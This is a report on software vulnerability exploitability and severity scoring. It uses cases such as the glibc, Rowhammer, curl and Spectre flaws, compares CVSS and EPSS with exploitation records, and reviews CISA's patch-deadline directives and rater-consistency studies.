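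Nobody in that exchange realised that John Haxby, an Oracle engineer, had reported the bug in 2005. Nobody who read his report mentioned security, and MITRE gave the bug a CVE only in August 2014. By 14 August, Ormandy (2014), in *glibc iconv_open buffer overflow*, thought everyone accepted that the flaw was exploitable, including on 64-bit machines. On 25 August he published a working exploit in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc __gconv_translit_find() exploit* (2014), complaining that others had "largely dismissed and downgraded" the flaw and had made little progress on it. According to McAllister (2014), in *CVE-2014-5119 glibc*, glibc's developers had removed the faulty feature by 26 August, and Red Hat shipped updates, rated "Important", on 29 August. The fix came six weeks after Ormandy reported the bug and nine years after Haxby did.

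Evans (2014), who wrote the exploit with Ormandy, acknowledged that it was difficult. It needed more than fifteen million command-line arguments, worked on the 32-bit edition of one Linux distribution and failed about one time in eight. On Ubuntu the same byte did no harm because a directory name there happened to have an even length. Evans wrote the exploit to stop the industry "quibbling about whether a given bug might be exploitable". The timing suggests that it sped up the fix, but the developers already planned to remove the feature, which had not worked for a decade, and an argument alone had changed Weimer's mind in July. By late August, low priority was probably a bigger obstacle than doubt that the bug was exploitable, though a reputation for being hard to exploit would explain the low priority.

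NVD's *CVE-2014-5119* entry scores the flaw 7.5 under CVSS version 2, based on a network attack that causes partial loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The exploit that Ormandy and Evans published required an account on the machine and gave complete control of it, so the score is for a different attack.

### Rowhammer and the reliability problem

Rowhammer is a defect in memory chips whose cells sit so close together that repeatedly reading one row can make a neighbouring row lose charge and flip some of its bits. In *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) tested 129 memory modules from three large manufacturers and found errors in 110, including every module made in 2012 or 2013. An ordinary program could cause these errors. The researchers believed that "some engineering effort" could turn them into an attack that took over a computer,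 and left that work to others.

Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that the first conference he and his co-authors tried rejected their row hammer paper in 2013, and that two of the six reviewers at the second voted against it. The industry already knew about the defect, since Intel had filed patent applications on "row hammer" in 2012.

In March 2015, Seaborn and Dullien published two working Rowhammer exploits on Project Zero's blog. One let an ordinary program read and change all the memory of a Linux machine. The pair saw flipped bits on 15 of the 29 laptops they tested. A new memory standard already contained countermeasures, so manufacturers must have known of the problem, but Kim and colleagues' paper was the only public material Seaborn and Dullien had seen that discussed its security implications. They suspected that manufacturers had treated Rowhammer as a reliability problem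 and assumed it was too hard to exploit, which would be consistent with the lack of public discussion.

CVSS grades vulnerabilities, and manufacturers regarded Rowhammer as a reliability problem, so the defect received no score. The only identifier that Seaborn and Dullien mention, CVE-2015-0565, covers a change to Google's own sandbox software.

Rowhammer also became easier to exploit as the chips changed. Kim and colleagues needed at least 139,000 reads to flip a bit. Because manufacturers have kept shrinking the cells, the figure for recent chips is around 10,000, according to Mutlu. Manufacturers advertised a later generation of memory as free of Rowhammer, but in 2020 Mutlu's group and its collaborators broke that memory's defences. A fair estimate of the difficulty in 2014 would have been badly out of date by 2020, even if attackers had learned nothing new.

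Researchers built a working Rowhammer exploit within a year of the paper on the flaw, although sceptics had thought nobody could. The attacks that Mutlu cites all come from researchers, so they are not evidence that criminals use it.

### A critical score for a harmless curl bug

In July 2019 Jason Lee reported an overflow in curl, a program that transfers data over the internet. Users can tell curl how many seconds to wait before it retries a failed transfer. If someone set an extremely long wait, the number became too big for the variable that stored it and wrapped round, so curl might retry after a few seconds or minutes instead. Daniel Stenberg, curl's maintainer, told Lee this was a bug and not a security problem, and released a fix that September.

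Four years later Stenberg learned that somebody had obtained an identifier, CVE-2020-19909, for the same bug, and that the NVD had rated it 9.8. In *CVE-2020-19909 is everything that is wrong with CVEs* (2023) he concluded that nobody at the NVD had looked at the code, although the entry linked to his fix. The vector described a server that any stranger can take over completely. In *Bogus CVE follow-ups* (2023) he quotes the NVD's reply, which justified the score by its policy of assuming the worst when details are missing. With more information available, the NVD offered 3.3, for a local attack by someone with an ordinary account that slightly disrupts service. Lower impact ratings account for about 4.5 of the 6.5 points of the drop. The NVD cited discussions on Reddit as evidence for the new score, and as far as Stenberg knew, no curl developer had taken part in them.

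Ubuntu marked its version as unaffected. One commenter on Stenberg's post reported that Amazon's Linux rated the bug 4.0, and another calculated a score of 2.4. Stenberg thought 3.3 was less silly than 9.8 but still wrong, because the bug wasn't a vulnerability at all.

MITRE refused Stenberg's request to reject the entry, saying that curl might send network traffic much more often than the user had asked for. He replied that if several transfers in a row were an attack, every web browser would be committing one. Some people objected that the C language leaves the result of this kind of overflow undefined, so in principle a compiler could produce code that does anything. Stenberg called such arguments "philosophical thought exercises" and pointed out that anyone could test the bug on many platforms and compilers.

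Stenberg's confidence resembles that of ISS in 2002, and developers are often wrong about their own code. But he was on firmer ground because of who supplies the bad input. In the Apache case, any stranger on the internet could supply it. In the glibc case, a local user supplied it to a program running with administrator rights, and so could gain powers that he or she lacked. Someone who types an absurd delay into curl gains nothing. A script that passed outsiders' numbers to that option would be an exception, but an unusual one. Stenberg's argument depends on who has access, which other people can check. ISS and Weimer were predicting what a computer would do once its memory was corrupted, and that is much harder to get right.

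### How a CVE comes to be marked as disputed

Stenberg had asked for a rejection, which withdraws a record. The DISPUTED tag leaves the record in place and warns readers that people disagree about it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, the tag can be temporary or indefinite.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, an objector first sends reasons to the CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) that assigned the identifier. If the CNA finds them clear and valid, it updates the record. A dissatisfied objector can escalate to the "Root", the organisation that oversees that CNA, then to the top-level Root above it, and finally to a council of the Roots, which decides what the record contains. If the dispute is valid but the CNA won't change the record, a designated CNA of last resort adds the "disputed" tag.

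Stenberg decided to turn curl into a CNA because he saw no other way to prevent entries like CVE-2020-19909. A maker that is its own CNA decides first whether a reported flaw in its product is a vulnerability, but its decision isn't necessarily final. The CVE Board has discussed a case in which a CNA reported a flaw on behalf of a researcher, the maker disagreed that it was a vulnerability, and the reporting CNA published the record itself. In June 2026 curl won a similar dispute. According to Stenberg's *a CVE dispute*, a researcher appealed curl's refusal to issue an identifier, and MITRE, acting as top-level Root, ruled that the bug was not a vulnerability.

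Formal disputes over CVE records are rare. Tod Beardsley, a member of the CVE Board, counted them in runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026). Of 40,480 records numbered for 2025, 120 (about 0.3%) were tagged as disputed in January 2026, and another 18 had been rejected after a dispute. Among the 2024 records, 105 were still tagged and 82 had been rejected after a dispute. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, or that the process may be so tiresome that only very annoyed people start it. The counts don't distinguish between these explanations, and they include disputes about things other than exploitability.

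### Spectre and its missing attacks

Researchers disclosed Spectre and a related flaw, Meltdown, in January 2018. Both are in the processors of billions of devices. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out early, and an attacker can use traces of that early work to infer data that should be out of reach. CERT/CC described data leaking between programs or within a single program. The attacker needs to run code on the machine, through an account or possibly through a web page's JavaScript.

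Spectre's discoverers had demonstrated the attack, but people doubted whether it justified the fixes, which included new processor microcode and changes to operating systems and browsers and made some machines slower. CVSS version 3.1 gives Spectre 5.6, a medium rating, if a scorer treats it as a local attack that needs an ordinary account, depends on difficult conditions and leaks secrets across a security boundary. That is far below the curl bug's first score.

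SecurityWeek reported that in 2021 a researcher noticed someone had uploaded Spectre exploits to VirusTotal, a service that scans suspicious files, and that experts disagreed about whether this mattered. The Record's *First Fully Weaponized Spectre Exploit Discovered Online* traced a working exploit to Canvas, a commercial tool that companies use to test their own defences. Pirated copies of Canvas had been changing hands in private chat channels since at least October 2020, and one turned up on an underground hacking forum. Criminals could therefore have had a working exploit for years, but there seems to be no public record of a confirmed attack that used it.

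The fixes might explain the absence of attacks, because they would have closed off the best targets. Based on SecurityWeek's account, though, many devices probably stayed unpatched, partly because of the slowdown, so the fixes are unlikely to be the full explanation. An attacker who can already run code on a machine also probably has simpler ways to steal data from it. The main exception is computers shared by many customers, where a leak between programs could expose one customer's data to another. The record could also be incomplete, because an attack that only reads memory may leave no trace in ordinary logs, as with Heartbleed.

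Spectre has not gone away. In May 2025 researchers at ETH Zürich showed a new way to leak memory on all modern Intel processors, which The Hacker News linked to Spectre. As far as anyone can see, the doubters have so far been right about how attackers would behave. That doesn't show the fixes were a waste, because nobody knows what attackers would have done with billions of unprotected machines.

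### Whether finders should have to show a working exploit

Evans objected to demanding an exploit mainly because of the time it takes. He wrote of a long history of flaws that people had declared unexploitable and that turned out to be exploitable, and he thought the effort spent arguing about exploitability would be better spent on fixes. The glibc bug supports his point. The original mistake was a 3 that should have been a 4, while the exploit took weeks of expert work and a bizarre chain of tricks. When a fix takes that much less work than proving a flaw exploitable, a maker that insists on proof has the wrong priorities.

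Demanding a working exploit also rewards secrecy. A maker that publishes little about its product makes exploits harder to write and can then point out that nobody has written one. Seaborn and Dullien thought more public disclosure might have led people to recognise Rowhammer as a security problem sooner. They also couldn't tell which machines were safe, because manufacturers hadn't published the details of their defences. A commenter on Stenberg's post similarly predicted that if only maintainers could file CVEs, many would hide flaws instead. Demanding proof also puts the public at risk. GOBBLES and Ormandy both published exploits to win an argument, which made those exploits available to attackers.

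The best argument for requiring an exploit is the burden that claims without one place on the people who have to deal with them. Databases around the world copied Stenberg's 9.8 from the NVD, and every organisation that ran curl then had a supposedly critical flaw to deal with. Another commenter described four years on an open-source project whose users ran scanners over it and made roughly fifty demands for fixes to flaws in the libraries it used. None of the flaws was exploitable in that project. A developer of haproxy, which distributes web traffic, guessed that only a quarter to a third of CVEs really concern security, and blamed researchers who want an entry for their CV. These are anecdotes from irritated people, but the burden is real. Mill, in *Everything People Don't Get About CVEs*, replied from the security side that Stenberg had every right to be frustrated but that developers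 misunderstand how security teams rate and use the entries.

Valid reports can also overburden maintainers. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 5, 2026*, complains of a "tsunami" of good reports, more than one a day. A week later, according to *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, a security firm's review, done in cooperation with OpenAI, had added twenty-two more issues, of which curl had so far confirmed one as a vulnerability. The release later that month fixed a record eighteen vulnerabilities, according to *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*. Then curl stopped taking vulnerability reports for all of July, according to Feedbagel's *curl project pauses vulnerability reporting for July 2026*. A maintainer with that many valid reports needs some way to prioritize them, and a working exploit is at least evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's reputation.

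Requiring a full exploit seems too strict, and a lighter requirement would have served better in these disputes. The finder could have to show that an attacker can reach the faulty code and gain something they don't already have by doing so. Ormandy's first message came close to showing this with one command, and everyone agreed from the first day that strangers could trigger the Apache bug. The curl entry would have failed this test. Spectre would have passed, though that would not have shown whether anyone would use it.

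### Why these cases give no rate

Three of these five verdicts were wrong and two were defensible, but that is not a reliable estimate of how often "theoretical" is wrong, because these cases are famous for their surprising outcomes. When an engineer calls a bug unexploitable and nobody ever exploits it, there is usually no record that the engineer said so. Evans's long history of mistaken verdicts has the same gap, since people who write exploits remember the ones that worked. Weimer's remark that Ormandy was "usually right" is about the closest these records come to a rate, and it describes one unusually good researcher.

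The delays are misleading too. It took two days to overturn the Apache verdict and six weeks to settle the glibc one, but a delay can be measured only for verdicts that have been overturned. Others may be overturned later or never. Finding out how often the label fails would require grading a large set of flaws in advance and tracking all of them, including those for which no exploit appears.

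## Exploitation records compared with severity scores

Nobody kept a list of every bug that engineers dismissed as theoretical, but the NVD has severity scores for a very large number of flaws, most of which have no recorded attack. Researchers can compare those scores with records of real attacks. The Base score isn't supposed to predict attacks, as FIRST could fairly object. But organisations use it to decide what to fix first, and US government rules have required them to, so it matters how well it works for that purpose.

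### Attacked flaws as patients

Allodi and Massacci (2014), in *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies*, studied software vulnerabilities with the design researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Those researchers compared the past habits of lung cancer patients with those of similar healthy people. In the software study, exploitation in the wild took the place of the disease, and a high CVSS score that of smoking.

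The two University of Trento researchers describe their data in an earlier version of the paper, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013). They took 49,599 flaws from the NVD. Their record of exploitation was a list of 1,277 flaws that the antivirus company Symantec had seen exploited by viruses and network attacks. They also collected 8,122 flaws that had demonstration code in Exploit-DB, a public archive, and 114 flaws from more than ninety exploit kits, which are packages that criminals buy and put on a web server to attack visitors' computers.

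About half of the attacked flaws (612) scored 9 or more. Another 272, or one in five, scored below 6, so a busy team would probably leave them unpatched. Most high-scoring flaws had no recorded attack. The NVD held 7,026 flaws scoring 9 or more, over eleven times the 612 that Symantec had seen attackers use.

Raw counts can mislead because Symantec may never look at obscure software. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples of NVD flaws whose impact ratings matched those of the attacked flaws, repeated the draw 400 times and took the median result. In the matched sample, Symantec had recorded attacks on 5% of the flaws scoring 6 or more and on 1.4% of the rest. A cut-off of 6 caught 92% of the attacked flaws but also 76% of the flaws with no recorded attack.

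The 2014 article concluded that fixing a flaw just because it has a high CVSS score is equivalent to picking flaws at random. Evidence about attackers helped more. In the earlier version's figures, Symantec had seen attacks on 12% of the flaws that had demonstration code and a score of 6 or more, compared with 82% of the flaws that were in the exploit kits and had such a score.

Calling the scores "random" seems too harsh. A flaw scoring 6 or more was over three times as likely to have a recorded attack as one scoring less, and the gap looks negligible mainly because attacks are rare. Allodi and Massacci compared the difference of 3.5 percentage points with the 43% protection that seat belts give, but 43% is the share of deaths that belts prevent among people who would otherwise have died. If they had measured belts as they measured CVSS, by the difference in the chance of dying, belts would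 also seem to have almost no effect.

The matching also biases the comparison against CVSS. Impact is one half of the score, so comparison flaws chosen for having the same impact ratings tend to score high. The share of flaws with no recorded attack that scored below 6 was 44% without matching and 24% with it. The study's evidence is stronger against the cut-off than against the score. More than half of the flaws in the NVD scored 6 or higher, so a team following that rule would have to fix most of the database.

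The exploitability part of the score hardly separated attacked flaws from the others, because almost every flaw on every list got between 8 and 10. The impact part did separate them. About half of the attacked flaws allowed a complete loss of both confidentiality and integrity, compared with a fifth of the flaws in the NVD. Attackers also seemed willing to put in more effort for a larger gain: flaws of medium complexity and high impact made up 33% of the attacked list but only 8% of the NVD. Under version 2, the scoring rules of the time, judgments of what an attacker would gain helped somewhat in predicting which flaws attackers would exploit, but judgments of difficulty helped very little.

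These results all depend on the attacks Symantec could detect. Its products protect computers in general, so they are likely to miss an attack aimed at one company. Its list also recorded whether an attack had occurred, but not the number of attacks.

### Coverage and efficiency

Later studies mostly report two measures. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a rule catches. Efficiency is the share of fixes that go to exploited flaws. This example assumes 1,000 flaws, of which attackers exploit 13, close to the recent rate, and a team that could follow any of these rules. The results for the last two rules are invented for illustration.

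| Rule | Flaws fixed | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything | 1,000 | 13 | 100% | 1.3% |
| Pick 500 at random | 500 | 6.5 on average | 50% | 1.3% |
| Fix a broad group rated severe | 500 | 10 | 77% | 2% |
| Fix a short list of likely targets | 40 | 8 | 62% | 20% |

Choosing flaws at random gives an efficiency of 1.3% however many are chosen, so a useful rule must do better. The short list requires 460 fewer fixes than the broad group but misses two more exploited flaws. Whether that is a good trade depends on which two it misses. Both measures give equal weight to an attack that defaces a web page and one that shuts down a hospital, so a rule can do well on both and still miss the most harmful flaw.

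*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) applied the measures to 6,550 real flaws, 276 of them exploited. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 9 or more took 813 fixes and caught 69 exploited flaws, a coverage of 25% and an efficiency of 8.5%. Lowering the cut-off to 8 doubled the number of fixes and raised coverage to 49%, with an efficiency of 8.2%. Picking flaws at random would have had an efficiency of 4.2%, so high CVSS scores did about twice as well as chance. Fixing only flaws scored 10 raised efficiency to just 9.5%, which suggests that the highest scores do little to distinguish exploited flaws from the rest.

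### Forecasting attacks

The same 2019 paper proposed EPSS, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, which FIRST now publishes alongside CVSS. Each day, EPSS estimates the chance, between 0 and 1, that someone will exploit a given CVE in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists the main inputs: the software's vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in its description, its CVSS metrics, mentions online and any public exploit code. A machine-learning model looks for combinations of these inputs that have been associated with recorded attacks. EPSS therefore uses severity judgments only as far as they have helped predict attacks. It doesn't account for the damage an attack would do or for a particular organisation's defences. FIRST doesn't release the underlying data or the model, so outsiders can check the forecasts but not how the model produced them.

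*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) compared EPSS version 3 with EPSS version 2 and CVSS, using each to select about the same number of flaws to fix. Choosing flaws with a CVSS score of 9.1 or more gave 33.5% coverage and 6.1% efficiency. EPSS version 2 gave 69.9% and 18.5%, and version 3 gave 90.4% and 24.1%. To reach 82% coverage, a team would have had to fix 58.1% of all CVEs using CVSS, compared with 7.3% using EPSS version 3.

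Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security, which trains the model, reports in *EPSS V5 Is Here* that version 5 scored 0.633 on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, and random guessing would score about 0.025.

The two systems often rank different flaws as urgent. Cisco Talos' *Don't swing at everything* reports that 95% of the about 3,700 flaws with a CVSS score of 9 or more have an EPSS estimate below 5%. Only 32 have an estimate of 50% or more, and 25 of those were already in CISA's KEV catalogue.

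The most favourable figures for EPSS come from people who build it. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder, independent test. They reconstructed the scores of CVEs published between 17 March and 31 December 2025 as they stood 30 days after publication. They excluded flaws already in CISA's catalogue, then selected 5% of the remaining 38,368 by each system's scores. Over the following 180 days, CISA added 40 of the 38,368 to the catalogue. The EPSS version 4 selection included 16 of these and the CVSS selection included 5, while a random selection would have included two on average. Twenty-one of the 40 were in neither selection.

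Among flaws published in the first three months of 2026, the order reversed: CVSS caught 4 out of 11 and EPSS caught 3. That second result is nearly worthless because of ties. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by order of publication, and so many flaws score exactly 9.8 that this rule filled most of the places on both CVSS lists. Different choices among the tied flaws could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5 catches in early 2026, and from 3 to 9 in the 2025 group, still well short of 16. The CVSS results also depended heavily on scores from organisations other than the NVD, without which CVSS would have caught one flaw in 2025 and none in early 2026.

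The two tests measured different things, so the drop from 90% coverage to 40% is less alarming than it looks. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reports evidence of attacks on around 12,000 flaws every month. Most of these must be old flaws that attackers use repeatedly, since companies that track exploitation add only about a thousand newly exploited flaws a year. Martinuz and Ceravolo tested how well first attacks on new flaws can be forecast, which is much harder than recognising flaws that attackers already use.

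One flaw in their study, CVE-2025-68613, shows how much the EPSS forecast depends on events. A week after publication, it had a CVSS score of 9.9 from an organisation other than the NVD and an EPSS estimate of 3.5%, which was enough to put it in the top 5%. By day 30 the flaw itself hadn't changed, but its EPSS estimate had risen to 64%. The NVD had also issued its own rating of 8.8 by then, so the flaw fell out of the CVSS list. CISA added it to the catalogue in March 2026.

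EPSS estimates the chance that a flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days, so it doesn't directly estimate whether someone has already exploited it. In May 2025 NIST proposed a metric for past exploitation, called Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities (LEV). Peter Mell and Jonathan Spring, who had earlier tested the CVSS formula against expert opinion, designed it to combine all the EPSS estimates a flaw has had since publication, so low monthly estimates can add up to a large probability. For example, if the estimate was 5% in each of twelve successive 30-day periods, the chance that nobody exploited the flaw is 0.95 to the twelfth power, or 54%, and the chance that someone did is 46%.

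NIST presents LEV as a lower bound and intends it partly for estimating how complete the KEV catalogues are. But the calculation treats each month as independent, which is doubtful because attackers who have ignored a flaw for eleven months may well have a reason to ignore it in the twelfth. Any errors in EPSS also carry over into LEV, and when NIST published the proposal it was still looking for partners with attack data to test LEV against.

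### Flaws that AI found in 2026

VulnCheck, a company that sells information about exploits, keeps its own KEV catalogue. Its *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that 45% more CVEs were published in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number of flaws with new evidence of exploitation rose only 10%, to 495. VulnCheck added 1.4 flaws to its catalogue for every 100 CVEs published, down from a peak of 2.7 in late 2023.

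AI tools account for only part of the rise in disclosures. *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, also points to organisations clearing backlogs, more security advisories on GitHub, and closer attention to open-source projects that few people had examined before. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) gives AI a larger role. Its September analysis found that AI was measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation, and the types of flaws people were finding.

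VulnCheck looked separately at 1,061 flaws found with the help of AI. It had confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, and concluded that AI-discovered flaws are no more likely to attract attackers than other flaws. It also tracked Project Glasswing, Anthropic's effort, announced in April 2026, to find flaws with its Claude models. Anthropic reported 23,019 findings. VulnCheck could match 126 of them to published CVEs, and attackers had exploited one of those.

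The match between 1.3% and 1.4% is weak evidence of agreement because the two figures measure different things. The 1.3% is the share of one group of flaws that attackers have used so far. The 1.4% is the number of newly exploited flaws of any age divided by the number of CVEs published in the same six months, and about 30% of those exploited flaws were more than a year old. The case counts are also small. With 14 cases out of 1,061, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7% to 2.2%, and a single case out of 126 fits almost any rate below 4%.

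How people found these flaws matters more. Most of the AI-assisted finds in such a list probably came from researchers and software makers, who report a flaw privately so that a patch can be ready before the flaw is public. Most of the Glasswing findings had no public record that an attacker could read. One would hope to see a low rate of exploitation under those conditions, but that rate doesn't show what would happen if attackers used similar tools to find flaws first.

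Evidence on whether attackers are exploiting flaws faster is mixed. The median time from a CVE's publication to the first evidence of exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days. But the share of newly exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. About 200 flaws were exploited within a month of publication, much the same as in 2024 and 2025. AI models can write exploits in laboratory tests, but that ability had not yet visibly raised these counts. VulnCheck called the capabilities overhyped relative to the evidence, but warned that exploitation often follows publication by months or years.

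### What an empty record is worth

All of these comparisons treat a flaw with no recorded attack as one that nobody attacked. Records miss attacks for several reasons, the first being that most attacks reach few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of EPSS data, found that half of all known exploited CVEs never show up in more than 0.02% of organisations. A security company could watch thousands of networks and easily miss an attack that reaches one organisation in 5,000.

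To enter CISA's KEV catalogue, a flaw needs reliable evidence of exploitation, a CVE identifier and a clear remedy, according to *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the catalogue. VulnCheck runs real vulnerable machines as bait to study attackers. In the first half of 2026 it saw them use 61 newly exploited flaws, only 12 of which were in CISA's catalogue. The missing ones included two flaws in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, which intruders used to steal credentials and install cryptocurrency miners. VulnCheck sells the kind of information that CISA's catalogue lacks, so it has a reason to advertise the gap, but attacks on its own machines are hard to dispute.

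If attackers exploited 20 of the flaws in the set of 1,000 and the records included only 13 of those, then 7 of the 987 flaws with no recorded attack were also exploited. That is 0.7%, compared with 2% for a flaw chosen at random. An empty record therefore cuts the estimated risk by about two-thirds, but the risk is low mainly because attacks are rare in general. For a flaw like Heartbleed, whose exploitation left nothing in the usual logs, an empty record should barely change the estimate. Unrecorded attacks can also make forecasting rules look better than they are. A rule that catches 10 of the 13 recorded flaws has a measured coverage of 77%, but if it misses all seven unrecorded ones, its real coverage is 50%.

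A lack of recorded exploitation is even less useful for predicting whether a flaw will be exploited later. More than a hundred of the 495 newly exploited flaws in early 2026 had been public for over a year without any evidence of exploitation.

Fixes distort the records in the other direction, as they may have done for Spectre. If security teams patch the highest-scoring flaws first, the scores look worse at predicting attacks partly because people acted on them. None of the studies above measures this effect. It could be large for the few flaws that make the news and is probably small for the thousands that score 9.8 and get no special attention.

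### Deadlines for US federal agencies

Three of CISA's binding operational directives, which civilian federal agencies must obey, show how the official use of severity scores has changed. The 2019 directive, BOD 19-02, set repair deadlines by CVSS severity. Agencies had 15 days to fix critical flaws and 30 days to fix high-severity ones on internet-accessible systems.

In November 2021, BOD 22-01 added the KEV catalogue. Agencies had two weeks to fix a listed flaw, or six months if its identifier dated from before 2021. CISA reasoned that attackers had used less than 4% of all known flaws, and that many critical flaws were complex and had no known attacks. It added that some of the most damaging attacks had chained flaws rated high, medium or even low. CISA also reported that attackers had used half of the known exploited flaws within two days of disclosure. VulnCheck's 2026 figures suggest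 a slower pace, with about 39% exploited within a month, though the two counts cover different years and sources.

The catalogue works as a list of things to fix at once, but as a way of grading flaws it has the same weakness as grading by damage. CISA recommended using it together with a broader framework such as Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). CISA's own version of SSVC is a decision tree for government use. An analyst answers a few questions with fixed choices, and each combination of answers leads to an action. Because SSVC assigns no points to answers such as "automatable", it avoids the objection to arithmetic on ordered categories, though someone still has to judge which action each combination deserves.

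On 10 June 2026 CISA replaced both directives with BOD 26-04, which uses this method. CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) warns that attackers' use of AI "may further narrow the time defenders have to react" after a patch comes out. It asks four questions about each flaw on each machine:

- Is the machine publicly exposed?
- Is the flaw in CISA's KEV catalogue?
- Can an attacker automate all the steps needed to exploit it?
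- Would the attacker gain partial or total control?

CISA publishes answers to the last three for every CVE, so agencies have to work out only the first. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists the deadlines for all sixteen combinations:

| Attacker can automate it | Control gained | Not in KEV, not exposed | Not in KEV, exposed | In KEV, not exposed | In KEV, exposed |
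|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Partial | Next upgrade | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days |
| No | Total | Next upgrade | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days, plus investigation |
| Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days | 3 days, plus investigation | 3 days, plus investigation |

"Next upgrade" means the machine's next scheduled major upgrade or rebuild, which may be years away. "Investigation" means checking whether an attacker has already got in.

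Two of the four questions, on automation and control, still grade potential. For a flaw on an exposed machine with no known attacks, the answers to those two questions alone can move the deadline from 60 days to 3. The deadline is three days if attackers could exploit the flaw automatically for total control, and a KEV listing then adds only the investigation. The questions are also much coarser than the CVSS metrics. The control question has two levels, while CVSS 4.0 has three levels for each of six kinds of damage.

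Heartbleed would probably have counted as automatable with partial control, since an attacker got only scraps of the server's memory. Agencies would have had 14 days to patch an exposed server after the announcement, and 3 days once CISA had listed the flaw. Given how quickly the thefts began, 14 days would have been too long. The rules would have worked even less well for the glibc flaw. It gave total control, but only to someone who already had an account on the machine, so CISA's analysts would probably have rated it not automatable. Agencies could then have left it unpatched on internal machines until the next upgrade, however good Ormandy's exploit was, unless CISA had evidence of attackers using the flaw.

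Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, analyzed more than 154,000 CVEs that CISA had rated and found that attackers could not automate attacks on 61% of those in active use. A team that fixed only automatable flaws would therefore miss most of the flaws that attackers use. The automation question could still be useful. If, for example, only 10% of unexploited flaws were automatable, the 39% among exploited flaws would be a strong signal, but Tenable doesn't give the rate for unexploited flaws.

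BOD 26-04 also accepts the risk of leaving many flaws unfixed for a time. According to Tenable's *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), CISA tried the rules at one large civilian agency and put about 1% of the flaws it found there in the three-day group and more than 60% in the group that could wait for the next upgrade. Some deferral is unavoidable. Tenable cites Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, which found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of KEV flaws during 2025, down from 38% the year before, and took a median of 43 days to finish.

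Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* explains that after an agency sets a deadline, taking the machine off the internet can lengthen it and a new KEV listing can shorten it. FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, has also told providers to adopt matching rules by 7 December 2026.

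## Scoring experiments with human and AI raters

CISA answers three of the four questions in its new directive, so federal agencies can't disagree about them. CVSS has no central scorer. Software makers, databases, researchers and consultants all produce scores, and FIRST intends them to reach the same score for the same flaw. If they don't, a team that ranks one scorer's 8.1 above another's 7.5 may be acting on a difference between the scorers more than a difference between the flaws.

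### How 196 CVSS users scored the same flaws

In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) tested 196 people who were using CVSS. They had scored flaws with it for 6.5 years on average, and about half rated themselves advanced or expert in version 3.1. Each participant read short descriptions of four out of eight flaws and scored them with a copy of FIRST's calculator. The researchers had asked experienced scorers beforehand which metrics caused arguments, and concentrated on Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope. They took the correct values from FIRST's published examples.

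Two of the flaws, one in Adobe Acrobat and one in Google's Chrome browser, let an attacker run code on a victim's computer through a doctored PDF. FIRST rates the Acrobat flaw Local, because another program fetches the file and passes it on, and the Chrome flaw Network, because the browser fetches the file itself. About 60% of participants chose Local for Acrobat, and about 70% chose Network for Chrome. Because of this distinction, the Acrobat flaw scores 7.8 and the Chrome flaw 8.8, although the two attacks would look much the same to a victim.

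Participants also disagreed about cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets malicious code to run in other people's browsers through a website they trust. When the victim had to click a crafted link, 76% said the attack required user interaction. When the code was stored on the site and ran for every visitor, only 58% did. FIRST counts visiting the site as interaction, so "required" was the correct answer in both cases.

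Scope, which records whether damage crosses into a system under separate control, was the worst of the three. One participant said asking ten people about it gets you "10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws where the researchers examined Scope, about 60% of participants chose Unchanged and 40% chose Changed. The split was the same whether the right answer was Unchanged, as for Acrobat, or Changed, as for cross-site scripting.

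Errors in different metrics can also cancel out. The official score for the stored cross-site scripting flaw is 5.4. A scorer who wrongly decides no user interaction is needed gets 6.4, and one who gets only Scope wrong gets 4.6. A scorer who makes both mistakes gets 5.4. Two people can therefore publish the same score while disagreeing about two of the eight metrics.

Years of experience made no difference to how well people scored. Consulting FIRST's documents helped, but only about a quarter of participants used them while scoring, and 30% had never read them. Personal factors together explained about 12% of the variation, and Wunder and colleagues concluded that the metrics were more of a problem than the people. FIRST seems to have reached a similar view. Version 4.0 drops Scope, and its new "passive" value for User Interaction suits a victim who only visits a page. It keeps the four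 Attack Vector values, so raters could still disagree about PDFs.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of their original flaws again, and 68% of these participants put at least one flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeated scores, 51 changed band, 27 upwards and 24 downwards. This nearly even split looks more like noise than like people becoming stricter or more lenient.

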